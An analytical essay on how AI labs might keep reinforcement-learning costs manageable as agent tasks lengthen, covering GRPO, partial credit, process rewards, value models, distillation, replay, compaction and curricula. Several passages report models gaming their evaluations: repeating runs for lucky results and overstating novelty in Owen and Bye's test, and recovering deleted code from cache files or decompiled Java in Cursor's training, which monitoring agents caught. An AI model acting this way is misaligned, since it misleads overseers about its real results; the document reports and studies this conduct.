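Better-documented cases show that small fixes can matter a lot. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the more precise final layer raised the ceiling. In *TasteVal*, a benchmark of AI research ability, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) found that a minimal change to how their agent reused text it had already processed cut the model's costs about fivefold without affecting its performance.

But bug fixes can explain only part of the steady progress. A lab that loses half its compute to bugs can at most double its useful compute by fixing them all, and one that loses 90% can gain at most tenfold. If longer tasks need ten times as much compute every year, even the lab that loses 90% would use up that gain within about a year.

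New bugs will also keep turning up. Patel asked whether training runs fail for a handful of reasons that a lab could fix permanently. The person he spoke to thought not, because each new scale brings new problems. Efficiency improves only if the share of compute lost to bugs falls, which doesn't happen if new bugs appear as fast as a lab fixes them. No lab publishes that share, and Goedecke doubts that even people inside the labs know it well.

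### AI systems that do the engineering

Much of this work is making code run faster and finding mistakes in it, and AI agents are getting better at both. If agents speed up this work, attempts could get cheaper even as tasks get longer, because models that can take on longer tasks would also be better at cutting the cost of each attempt.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested this in a pilot experiment on a closely related task. Participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The experiment compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

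Jaffe and Sherburn tested a different part of research, the choice of experiments. The model under test writes no code. It describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the model plans the next one from the results. Each run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours on the clock. There are eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task with the same coding agent, and compared the models with the best human attempt:

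compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed for a score ÷ chip time the model needed for the same score

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, the model would need about 17 hours of chip time to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours. An average run cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of frontier models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

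The models have become much quicker at reaching good results, but their final scores have improved more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, these scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

In a harder test, Owen and Bye (2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The standard for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which neither model had seen. In this method, recently developed by human researchers, a model learns from its own mistakes.

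On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but only 15% at equal running time, because its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get better-looking results by chance, and both overstated how new their methods were. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorized SDPO but still fell short of the published result.

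These findings conflict less than they appear to. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with an expert's attempt within a 40-hour chip budget. Owen and Bye compared models with a finished paper, which they could choose because its idea had worked. The models they describe also do not include Opus 5.5.

The two tests gave the same result on invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions by originality, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. A check of about 1,600 more experiments from the most successful runs also found none. In both tests, models also handled random variation badly. The strongest human runs in *TasteVal* began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check this.

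Clear feedback also helps the models considerably. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Agents have done even worse on open-ended questions without a clear score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents worked for up to six days on the questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors rejected both results.

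Making rollouts more efficient is closer to Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks than to inventing SDPO, because anyone can measure tokens per second within minutes and most of the useful tricks already exist. Speedruns, contests to train a small model as fast as possible, offer a similar test. Prime Intellect found large differences between models in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that on an image-recognition speedrun, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, while Fable also improved the low-level code that runs on the chip.

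Such low-level programs, called kernels, largely determine how much of a chip's speed a lab can use. Patel's contact doubted that AI would fully automate writing them soon, because even Nvidia's engineers took a long time to adapt their kernels to the company's Blackwell chips. A reader replied that those engineers probably worked mostly without strong AI, so their slow progress is weak evidence of what agents can do.

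OpenAI's internal records suggest that this kind of engineering is still hard for agents. OpenAI estimates that agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The last category is probably closest to the work that makes rollouts cheaper. People still do much of that work with AI's help, so AI could be speeding it up considerably even if agents usually fail when working alone.

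Anthropic staff who use the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR estimates the company's overall speedup at only 1.9-fold, or 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other labs' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The staff may be overestimating their gains, or they may be writing code much faster but still waiting for chips to run their experiments.

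## Getting more feedback from each attempt

The slowdown argument's central assumption is that the model gets one grade per attempt, however long the attempt is. Reducing the compute per attempt doesn't change this. But if labs can get more feedback from each attempt, longer attempts need not teach the model less per FLOP. Ethan Fast thinks RL on language models is closer to supervised learning, where every token has a target, than the argument assumes. However, Beren Millidge observes that value functions, stores of old attempts and repeated training on a model's own successes, all established ways to learn more from each attempt, have done worse on language models than plain policy gradients.

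### What GRPO learns from four attempts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common policy-gradient method for language models. DeepSeek introduced it in a paper on mathematics, according to *OR Else* (2026), and later used it to train R1. As in the plain policy gradient, the model makes a group of attempts at one task, the lab subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and training uses the result to make every token in that attempt more or less likely. In GRPO, the lab also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. The result is called the attempt's advantage. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change any token's probability.

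Suppose the model tries four times to add the saved basket to the online shop:

| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Found the right file and built the feature | 1 | +1 |
| B | Spent most of its tokens in the wrong file, then built the feature | 1 | +1 |
| C | Built nearly everything correctly but misspelled a field name | 0 | −1 |
| D | Never found where the shop stores its baskets | 0 | −1 |

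From this group, GRPO trains the model to favour what happened in A and B over what happened in C and D. It does not distinguish A from B or C from D, so it reinforces B's detour as strongly as A's direct route. It also penalizes C's hundreds of good decisions as heavily as the misspelling.

If A alone had passed, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58 each, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. The usual formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens, so a failed attempt of a million tokens receives half the penalty per token of one with 500,000. *OR Else* mentions a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, that removes a bias towards longer responses.

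GRPO is appealing because it needs no second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that labs often run it with far more attempts per prompt than older methods, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others. Running these extra attempts takes a lot of compute when each one lasts hours.

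### Partial credit, rubrics and model graders

A coding task usually has many tests, and the lab can reward the share that pass. Suppose the basket feature has twenty tests. A and B pass all of them, C passes 18 and D passes one. The advantages become +0.66 for A and B, +0.41 for C and −1.72 for D. C now gets a higher advantage than D, but because C scored above the average, GRPO also reinforces the misspelling.

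Partial credit helps most when every attempt fails. Four failed attempts would normally teach the model nothing, but if they passed 18, 12, five and one of 20 tests, the lab can still rank them. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so partial credit could keep many of those tasks usable for training. It can also mislead, since a checkout system that passes 18 of 20 tests may still charge customers twice. The right reward may also depend on the model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) used one reward design for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and another for a model with 7 billion.

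For work that no program can check, a lab can write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do, and have a language model grade against it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that model graders worked well for short answers with a known solution but poorly for open-ended writing. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing the usual reward model, which outputs a single number, with one that reasons about a rubric before it scores. The model in training grades its own answers, and DeepSeek uses RL to improve both the answers and the grading. DeepSeek reports very robust scoring with little human labelling. But a model that grades itself may miss its own errors, and more training wouldn't necessarily fix that.

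A more detailed grader also gives the model more ways to score well without doing the work. If the grader gives partial credit, a model can gain from faking a pass on even a few tests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which Cursor deleted a feature from a working program and used tests to reward the model for restoring it. In one case, the model worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside company's interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring agents.

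### Grading the steps

Process rewards grade the intermediate steps of an attempt as well as its result. They would let training penalize C's misspelling and keep the rest. DeepSeek tried them while developing R1 and reported three problems with them in 2025. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And if a model does the judging, the model in training learns to exploit it.

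Agents have made the first two problems easier. An agent works in turns, each with some reasoning and an action such as running a command, so the steps have clear boundaries. The computer's output often shows when a step went wrong, for instance because a command failed or an edit broke a test that used to pass. *LOGIGEN* (2026) extends GRPO with a reward for progress at each turn, so turns in the same attempt can receive different advantages. Exploitation is still a problem wherever a model judges the steps.

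A lab can also grade a step by running the rest of the task several times from just before the step and from just after it. Suppose the lab saves the agent's work on either side of the misspelling and runs eight continuations from each point. If six pass from the earlier point and only one passes from the later point, the misspelling probably hurt the agent's chances. This method needs no judge, but the lab has to run many partial rollouts and copy the agent's files and running programs at each branching point.

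*DeepSearch* (2025) builds a related tree search into RL for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training on the failed path in which the model had been most confident gave average scores 0.86 points higher than training on a random failed path. These were short problems, where a new branch takes far less compute than hours of an agent's work.

### Predicting the grade early

A value model, also called a critic, predicts the chance of success from any point in an attempt. In its purest form, the credit for a step is the change in that prediction:

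credit for a step = predicted chance of success after it − predicted chance before it

For attempt C, the value model's prediction might start at 50%, rise to 70% when the agent finds the right file, and drop to 10% at the misspelling. The good step then gets +20 points, the misspelling −60, and all later steps only −10 in total. A lab could also stop an attempt early when the prediction is low.

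All this depends on accurate predictions. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplified, usually makes its predictions with a value model about as large as the model it is training. DeepSeek argued that prediction becomes harder as reasoning gets longer, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start.

PPO has a setting, λ, that determines how much a step's credit depends on later events. An event k tokens later has weight λ^k. At the common default of 0.95, the weight falls below 1% after about 100 tokens, so in a rollout of 500,000 tokens, nearly every token's credit would come from the value model's predictions and almost none directly from the grade. If λ is 1, each token's credit is the final grade minus the prediction just before it. C's good step would score −50, its misspelling −70 and the later steps about −10. Training would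 penalize the later steps only slightly, but it would still penalize the good step heavily.

DeepSeek compared these settings on a mathematics benchmark, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95 and nearly matched it with λ at 1. This supports Millidge's observation, since the value model added a lot of computation without improving the results.

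On longer tasks, some developers have gone back to value models. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained with PPO and gives three reasons for choosing it over GRPO:

- An agent that summarizes its context or hands work to sub-agents splits one session into several pieces with different beginnings, which makes it hard to say which attempts belong in the same group.
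- During training, the value model can see information hidden from the agent, such as test results, which makes its predictions less noisy.
- Training can penalize a bad tool call without penalizing the whole attempt.

These are reasons for a design choice rather than a measured advantage. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), for example, tests a new method with a value model against both. Late in training, its value model predicted outcomes better than ordinary PPO's. But there was only one run per method and model size, and each value model was judged on different rollouts, so the comparison can't show that the value model itself was better.

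At least in research, value models now need less extra memory and compute. *Odysseus* (2026) trained a model to play a game lasting more than 100 turns. It used a small network that scores only whole turns, because a value model that scores every token nearly doubles memory and compute. *SAPO* (2026) uses the agent's own model to make the value predictions and needs only one attempt per task. With the compute for 64 attempts at the basket feature, a lab could instead try 64 different tasks.

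### Training on successful attempts

In rejection sampling, a lab discards the failures and trains on the successes as if they were ordinary text, so every token becomes a target, as in pretraining. This is almost a policy gradient. If a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and the lab doesn't subtract the average reward, failures contribute nothing to the policy gradient update, which becomes next-token training on the passes. Fast's claim is therefore right as a description of the update.

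It is less convincing as a claim about information. The model wrote those tokens itself, so the only outside information in half a million targets is that the attempt passed. Rejection sampling also discards anything the model could have learned from failed attempts, which may be part of why Millidge finds that repeatedly training a model on its own successes falls short of policy gradients.

The result is very different when a stronger model writes the successful examples. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples generated with R1 scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. A model of the same size trained with more than 10,000 steps of RL instead scored 47.0%. DeepSeek concluded that copying a stronger model is economical and effective, but that progress beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more RL.

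On long tasks, a strong model's solutions rarely include the situations that a weaker model's mistakes create partway through. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as a reason against training a model on its teachers' finished work, since the student gets no guidance in those situations.

### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student make the attempt and having a stronger model, the teacher, score each token the student wrote. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) gives the usual score:

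score of a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave the misspelled field name a 40% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is −3 in base-2 logarithms. Where the two agree, the score is about zero. Training now makes the misspelling in particular less likely, and the lab doesn't need to know whether the attempt passed.

On-policy distillation can use much less compute than RL. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a comparison by Qwen3's developers in which distillation reached 74.4% on the 2024 AIME with 1,800 GPU-hours, while RL reached 67.6% with 17,920. The GPU-hour figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher model.

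Several leading developers now use this method. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) lists models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Nvidia among those that learned from several teachers this way. For V4, DeepSeek merged the skills of more than ten specialist teachers into one model. It compared the student's probabilities with the teacher's for every possible next token, not just the one the student had written, because scoring single tokens made training noisy and often unstable. Xiaomi's training method for MiMo-V2-Flash can combine the teachers' scores with ordinary grades, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Motif 3* (2026) reports distilling from seven specialists using only the teachers' scores, with no grades for results. This training used one attempt per prompt, since there was no group average to calculate.

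This is supervised learning in much the sense Fast has in mind. But the teachers mostly learned their skills through RL. Six of Motif 3's seven specialists, for example, trained with GRPO. *Train4Merge* (2026) compared teachers trained by RL with teachers trained on worked examples, and the RL teachers produced stronger students in reasoning, perception and agent tasks. A lab therefore still has to train on sparse feedback once, but distillation lets it pass on the result using little compute.

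Running RL on a small model may reduce the compute needed to train a large one. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) studies a method that trains a small model with RL, records how its token probabilities changed, and uses those changes to train larger models. If the small model has a tenth of the parameters, each of its rollouts takes roughly a tenth of the compute. However, the small model must sometimes succeed at the task. The experiments were also limited to competition mathematics, and the larger models had at most 8 billion parameters.

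### One attempt under three kinds of feedback

Suppose a coding attempt takes 100,000 tokens. The amount of feedback depends heavily on who or what does the scoring:

| Feedback | Scores per attempt | Most it could convey | If task and attempt grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail grade | 1 | 1 bit | Still 1 score |
| Twenty tests | 20 | 20 bits, or 4.4 if the lab uses only the number passed | 200 scores, if someone writes the tests |
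| A teacher for every token | 100,000 | No comparable ceiling | 1,000,000 scores |

The tests reach the limit of 20 bits only if they are independent and each is equally likely to pass or fail. Real tests overlap: if the shop's program doesn't start, all twenty fail together and give no more information than a single grade would.

The teacher's 100,000 scores overstate the amount of useful feedback even more. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that two tokens can push the model in nearly the same direction, while others push it in directions specific to one attempt. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) tested how many scores matter by training on a random selection of tokens. With a student and teacher of 4 billion parameters each, training on 10% of the tokens gave 70.6% accuracy, training on 30% gave 72.6%, and training on all of them gave 71.2%.

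If a tenth is enough, the coding attempt yields about 10,000 useful scores. A lab can also choose which attempts to send to the teacher. In *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) picked failed attempts that had diverged from a successful one, and got comparable results on mathematics while the teacher processed only 3.5–5% as many tokens. If both reductions applied in full, they would leave an average of 500 scores per attempt, still 25 times as many as the tests provide.

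Scoring also takes relatively little compute. A teacher the same size as the student only has to read the attempt, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 8 for the student to generate the attempt and learn from it. Ignoring attention, the teacher adds about a quarter to the compute.

The last column of the table matters most for the slowdown argument. With a teacher, feedback grows in proportion to the length of the attempt, so feedback per FLOP hardly changes, whereas with a single grade it falls tenfold. Separate scores should also reduce the noise that made the harsher version of the argument so demanding.

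### Turning written feedback into a teacher

The best model in the world has no stronger model to learn from, but it can act as its own teacher when given extra information, a method called self-distillation. Cursor used a form of this for Composer 2.5, whose rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on, that one mistake among hundreds of calls barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at that turn, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates the model's output probabilities with the hint included. It then trains the model to move towards those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. Ordinary RL on the whole rollout continues alongside.

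This uses information that GRPO largely wastes. Attempts produce error messages, test output and other clues to what went wrong, and longer attempts usually produce more of them. Under GRPO, these clues affect training only through the final grade.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that self-distillation matched GRPO on reasoning with 7 to 10 times fewer updates, and with 50 to 100 times less compute once shorter contexts and smaller batches are counted. There is much less evidence for long tasks. *What and When to Distill* (2026) notes that researchers have studied such methods, including SDPO, mainly on simple reasoning tasks. SDPO is the method that AI agents failed to match in Owen and Bye's test. Cursor applied its hints to many behaviours, from coding style to communication, but did not quantify how much they improved the model.

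Cursor also gets feedback from its customers. In a separate process that takes about five hours per cycle, it turns billions of tokens of user interactions into reward signals and uses them to update the model. The attempts come from customers' work, so Cursor doesn't have to generate them for training.

### Using old attempts again

GRPO normally uses an attempt for one round of training and then discards it. Experience replay stores attempts and trains on them several times. If generating attempts takes 80 of every 100 hours of chip time and training takes 20, using each attempt twice cuts the chip time for the same number of updates to 60 hours. More reuse could not cut it below 20 hours, because the training itself would still take that long.

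*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* found that reusing stored attempts let a model with 7 billion parameters reach the same accuracy on a mathematics benchmark with up to 40% less compute. The model learned slightly less from each update, because the stored attempts came from older versions of it, but each update took less compute. Storing more attempts slowed learning further but made it more stable.

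Reusing attempts can destabilize training if they are stale. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (Yoo, Park and colleagues, 2026) deleted attempts past a certain age, kept fresh ones in every batch and favoured those with large advantages. Across three model sizes and five mathematics benchmarks, this method beat both GRPO and simple replay.

Replay can also preserve rare successes. *ExGRPO* (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that could solve few of its problems. Ordinary training collapsed, but replaying early lucky successes kept training going. Batches that were half old and half new worked best. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a technique from older RL research that also makes use of failures, by relabelling a failed attempt with whatever goal it did achieve. For example, an agent that failed to save the basket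 but built a working wish list would count as having succeeded at building wish lists.

These results weaken Millidge's case against replay, but only for fairly small models on short problems. Reusing attempts is more attractive on long agent tasks because each attempt takes more compute. It is also harder, because the model may have been updated several times by the time an attempt finishes.

### How much of the gap this could close

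A 40% saving from replay would account for a factor of 1.7, while the mildest version of the argument leaves a factor of 2 to 3 to explain. Distillation could account for more. Replay can't explain the 50- to 70-fold gap in the harsher version, but scores for individual steps or tokens might, because they reduce the noise directly.

Fast's description fits the later stages of training at several companies, where a teacher model scores every token, but it fits less well when a model is first learning a skill. DeepSeek and Motif 3 still used GRPO to train specialists in 2026, and Millidge is right that more elaborate methods long failed to beat it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little to show which of these methods they use on their longest tasks. When no model can yet do a task, a lab can't use a teacher that already knows how. It has to rely on tests, hints and grades, or on skills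 the model learned elsewhere.

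## Learning long tasks from shorter ones

A model may be able to do longer tasks than those it trained on. If it can learn most of the skills required from short tasks, its training rollouts can lengthen much more slowly than its time horizon, which would avoid much of the expected rise in training cost.

Rollout length would not have to grow much more slowly than time horizons. Time horizons grew 27-fold between March 2025 and November 2026, while total training compute grew 10- to 15-fold. In the mildest version of the argument, compute has to rise in proportion to rollout length, and labs would have had enough compute for rollouts to grow 10-fold. In the harsher version, compute has to rise with the square of the length, and they would have had enough for three- to fourfold growth.

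### How reliability compounds

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing H steps is then p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. To find the longest task that a model finishes with probability s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 80% success |
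|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 steps | about 2 steps |
| 99% | about 69 steps | about 22 steps |
| 99.9% | about 693 steps | about 223 steps |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 steps | about 2,231 steps |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the longest task a model can complete about ten times as long. A 27-fold rise in the horizon would therefore require raising per-step accuracy from 99% to about 99.96%.

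*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that short tests can make such progress seem to be slowing. On a ten-step test, raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% lifts the score from 90% to 99%. The next tenfold cut in errors adds less than one point, although each cut makes the longest task the model can complete about ten times longer.

If the formula holds, short tasks are also good practice for long ones. Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and a lab trains it on 100,000 steps. If the lab divides those steps into 10,000 tasks of ten steps, the model will fail about 100 tasks, and the mistake in each will be among only ten steps. Dividing them into 200 tasks of 500 steps would produce about 79 failures, each with 500 steps to search for the mistake. The short tasks give the model more failures to learn from, and the mistakes are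 much easier to find.

### Whether reliability stays constant

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models keep going when a task requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

They first tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet the best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, got less than half of its runs right by the fifteenth turn. If its error rate had been constant, its reliability would have been about 95% per turn. It did much better than that on the first turn, so its reliability must have fallen as the task went on.

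To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written. When all the answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Models made more mistakes when the history contained more wrong answers, and larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from training on next-token prediction, since a text full of errors usually continues with more errors.

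Reasoning models were the exception. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning did just as well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have trained them to focus less on continuing the text and more on getting the answer right. The test also removed their reasoning from previous turns, which may have helped them approach each turn afresh. Either way, these models didn't have the problem, though they had presumably never practised long sums of this kind.

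In a final test, Sinha and colleagues gave the models many words at once and measured how many they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. This task is easier than work in which each step depends on the one before, though, because a model can add numbers in any order.

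On more realistic work, the best public models now have a METR time horizon about twelve times as long as GPT-5's. If the formula applied to METR's tasks, they would make about a twelfth as many fatal mistakes per hour of human work as GPT-5. This comparison is rough because the tasks changed in between.

### Training on the same puzzle at different lengths

Sinha and colleagues tested models that were already trained. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, studied how task length affects training itself. They built tasks that followed the same rules and needed the same reasoning, and differed only in how many actions a solution took. They used Sudoku, where a puzzle with more empty cells takes more moves, as well as the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

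Most of the experiments used a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and a check used one with 4 billion, according to a summary by the paper index labindex. On longer versions of the same task, RL became unstable and performance collapsed. Kim and colleagues say this happened because the model rarely found a complete solution by chance, and because a failure did not show which action was wrong.

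They then shortened the tasks in two ways. One let the model take several actions at once, such as filling in three cells in a single turn. The other broke the puzzle into subgoals. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the example of a reward for each completed three-by-three block. If a model fills each cell correctly 90% of the time, it completes a puzzle with 30 empty cells only 4% of the time, but a block with three empty cells 73% of the time. It therefore has some successes to learn from long before it can finish a puzzle.

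Both changes made training stable and improved the results. According to labindex, training eventually collapsed when Kim and colleagues artificially lengthened the tasks again, which is good evidence that length caused the instability. Models trained on the shortened tasks also did better on tasks longer than those they had practised. In WisPaper's example, a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve some with 45.

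This result supports both the slowdown argument and the answer to it, since plain RL broke down as tasks got longer. But 45 cells is only 1.5 times as many as 30, far less than a 27-fold rise in time horizons. The models were also tiny by frontier standards, and a Sudoku puzzle takes much the same skill in every cell. WisPaper adds that the models did not generalize to puzzles that needed a solving technique they had not seen. A day of software work usually includes several things that a ten-minute task does not, so the Sudoku result may be weak evidence about such work.

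Other small experiments have found less transfer. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned by imitation to complete four-action workflows perfectly, but it succeeded on only 25% of workflows with eight actions and none with 16. Accumulated small errors cannot explain this, because a model that never fails at four actions should rarely fail at eight. Something about the longer workflows was new to the model, perhaps the number of earlier results it had to track. Training directly on the longer workflows, also with 800 example actions, gave high success rates, so in this case longer workflows did not require more training data. However, imitation learning gave the model a correct answer for every action, which RL does not.

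A lab can also make long tasks cheaply by chaining short ones together. *R-Horizon* did this with reasoning problems and found that even the most advanced reasoning models did considerably worse on the chains. RL on the chains improved performance on them, and it also led to scores on single 2024 AIME problems that were 7.5 points higher than those from RL on separate problems.

### Summarizing the work so far

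An agent that works for hours eventually fills its context, the text it can look back at. With context compaction, the agent summarizes its work when the context is nearly full, then continues from the summary, sometimes keeping its most recent steps as well. An agent rebuilding the shop's checkout might list the files it has changed, the tests that still fail and what it planned to do next.

Cassano and Rush's *Training Composer for longer horizons* describes how Cursor made summarization part of RL. A rollout becomes a chain of shorter stretches of work joined by summaries, and the final reward applies to every token in the chain. If a summary leaves out something important and the attempt fails, training makes that summary less likely too. The trained model's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, compared with more than 5,000 for a carefully prompted version without this training, and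 summarization caused half as much error. In one case, an early version of the model worked for 170 turns to get the video game Doom running on an unusual simulated processor, reducing more than 100,000 tokens of work to a summary of about 1,000.

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work this way. OpenAI reported that the model could work over millions of tokens on a single task, and had seen it keep going for more than 24 hours. Those figures are for the finished model, and OpenAI did not say how long the rollouts were in training.

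Zhipu has published more detail about its GLM models. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) limited the context to 64,000 tokens for one model and 80,000 for another, and allowed up to three summaries per rollout, so a rollout could be about four times as long as the context. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the larger model solved 66.4% of a sample of 200 tasks, 6.6 points more than before this training, with summaries allowed in both tests. Some of the gain presumably came from the extra RL rather than from learning to summarize, but the summaries clearly matter. When the researchers kept the same agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries, the success rate ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. Zhipu used the method to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters.

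Compaction also saves compute on attention. For the 100-billion-parameter model with full attention, splitting the 500,000-token basket rollout into five contexts of 100,000 tokens would cut its total compute to about a third. But the agent still has to finish the whole task before it gets a grade. *RECAP* (2026) notes that the final reward measures a summary's quality only indirectly, because so much else happens after the summary is written, and adds a separate training signal for each summary.

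On some problems, a lab can also avoid long rollouts. *Reasoning Cache* has the model reason for a short stretch, summarize it, and start again from the summary. RL trains the model on individual stretches, so training rollouts stay short, but the finished model can string many stretches together and keep improving at lengths about ten times those it saw in training. *QED-Nano* (2026) used the method to train a small model to prove theorems, with reasoning equivalent to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The method suits mathematics because the model can attempt an answer after any stretch, but partly finished software, such as half a checkout system, is harder to grade.

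### Dividing the work among subagents

An agent can also hand parts of a task to subagents, which are copies of itself or other models that work in their own contexts and report back. This leaves the main agent with fewer decisions to make. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found only one industrial system, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose developer had clearly disclosed using RL to train the main agent. Moonshot reports that K2.5 can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and that the later K2.6 can use up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps. Moonshot trained K2.5 with a measure meant to separate real parallel progress from busywork, so that the main agent could not score well simply by starting more subagents.

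Dividing a task among subagents does not stop errors from compounding. Suppose 100 subagents do 15 steps each, with 99% reliability per step. Each has an 86% chance of finishing its part correctly, but the chance that all 100 do so is less than one in a million, the same as for one agent doing all 1,500 steps. The benefit comes from checking the parts. If the main agent catches every failure and allows up to three attempts at each part, the chance of finishing everything rises to about 76%. Real checks miss some failures, and the parts also have to fit together.

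Success may therefore depend heavily on the software around the model, which decides when to summarize, retry or call for help. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that it is hard to separate this software's contribution to an agent's reliability from the model's. It leaves open whether reliability on long tasks improves with scale. METR's results suggest that it does, but they can't show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

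### Starting short and getting longer

In a staged curriculum, a lab begins with short tasks or tight limits and extends them as the model improves. *Long-MDR* (2026) trained research agents this way, starting with a low limit on tool calls and raising it to 75 turns. Early in training, extra turns mostly made failed attempts longer, so cutting them saved compute without losing much feedback. *KLong* (2026) instead extended the agent's time limit at each stage.

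According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor made a similar change, giving more weight in later stages of training to tasks that had taken many turns and a lot of reasoning. The report mentions that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls on a long task, but gives no average for training rollouts.

The best limit on turns depends on the task. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) compared limits in two training environments. A fixed limit of 50 turns helped on tasks that involved several apps, but made training unstable on a test of calling software functions. A limit that adjusted during training did best in both environments, for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Training with the adjusting limit also used 25% fewer tokens per update than ordinary GRPO at the point in training where GRPO used the most.

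### Persistence

Patel asks in *More open questions* what Anthropic and later its competitors figured out about long coding tasks, and whether it was anything more than accumulating training environments. Goedecke's pet theory is that agents had lacked persistence, and that they suddenly improved in October 2025 because training on longer and longer records of agents' work had made them less likely to give up or take shortcuts.

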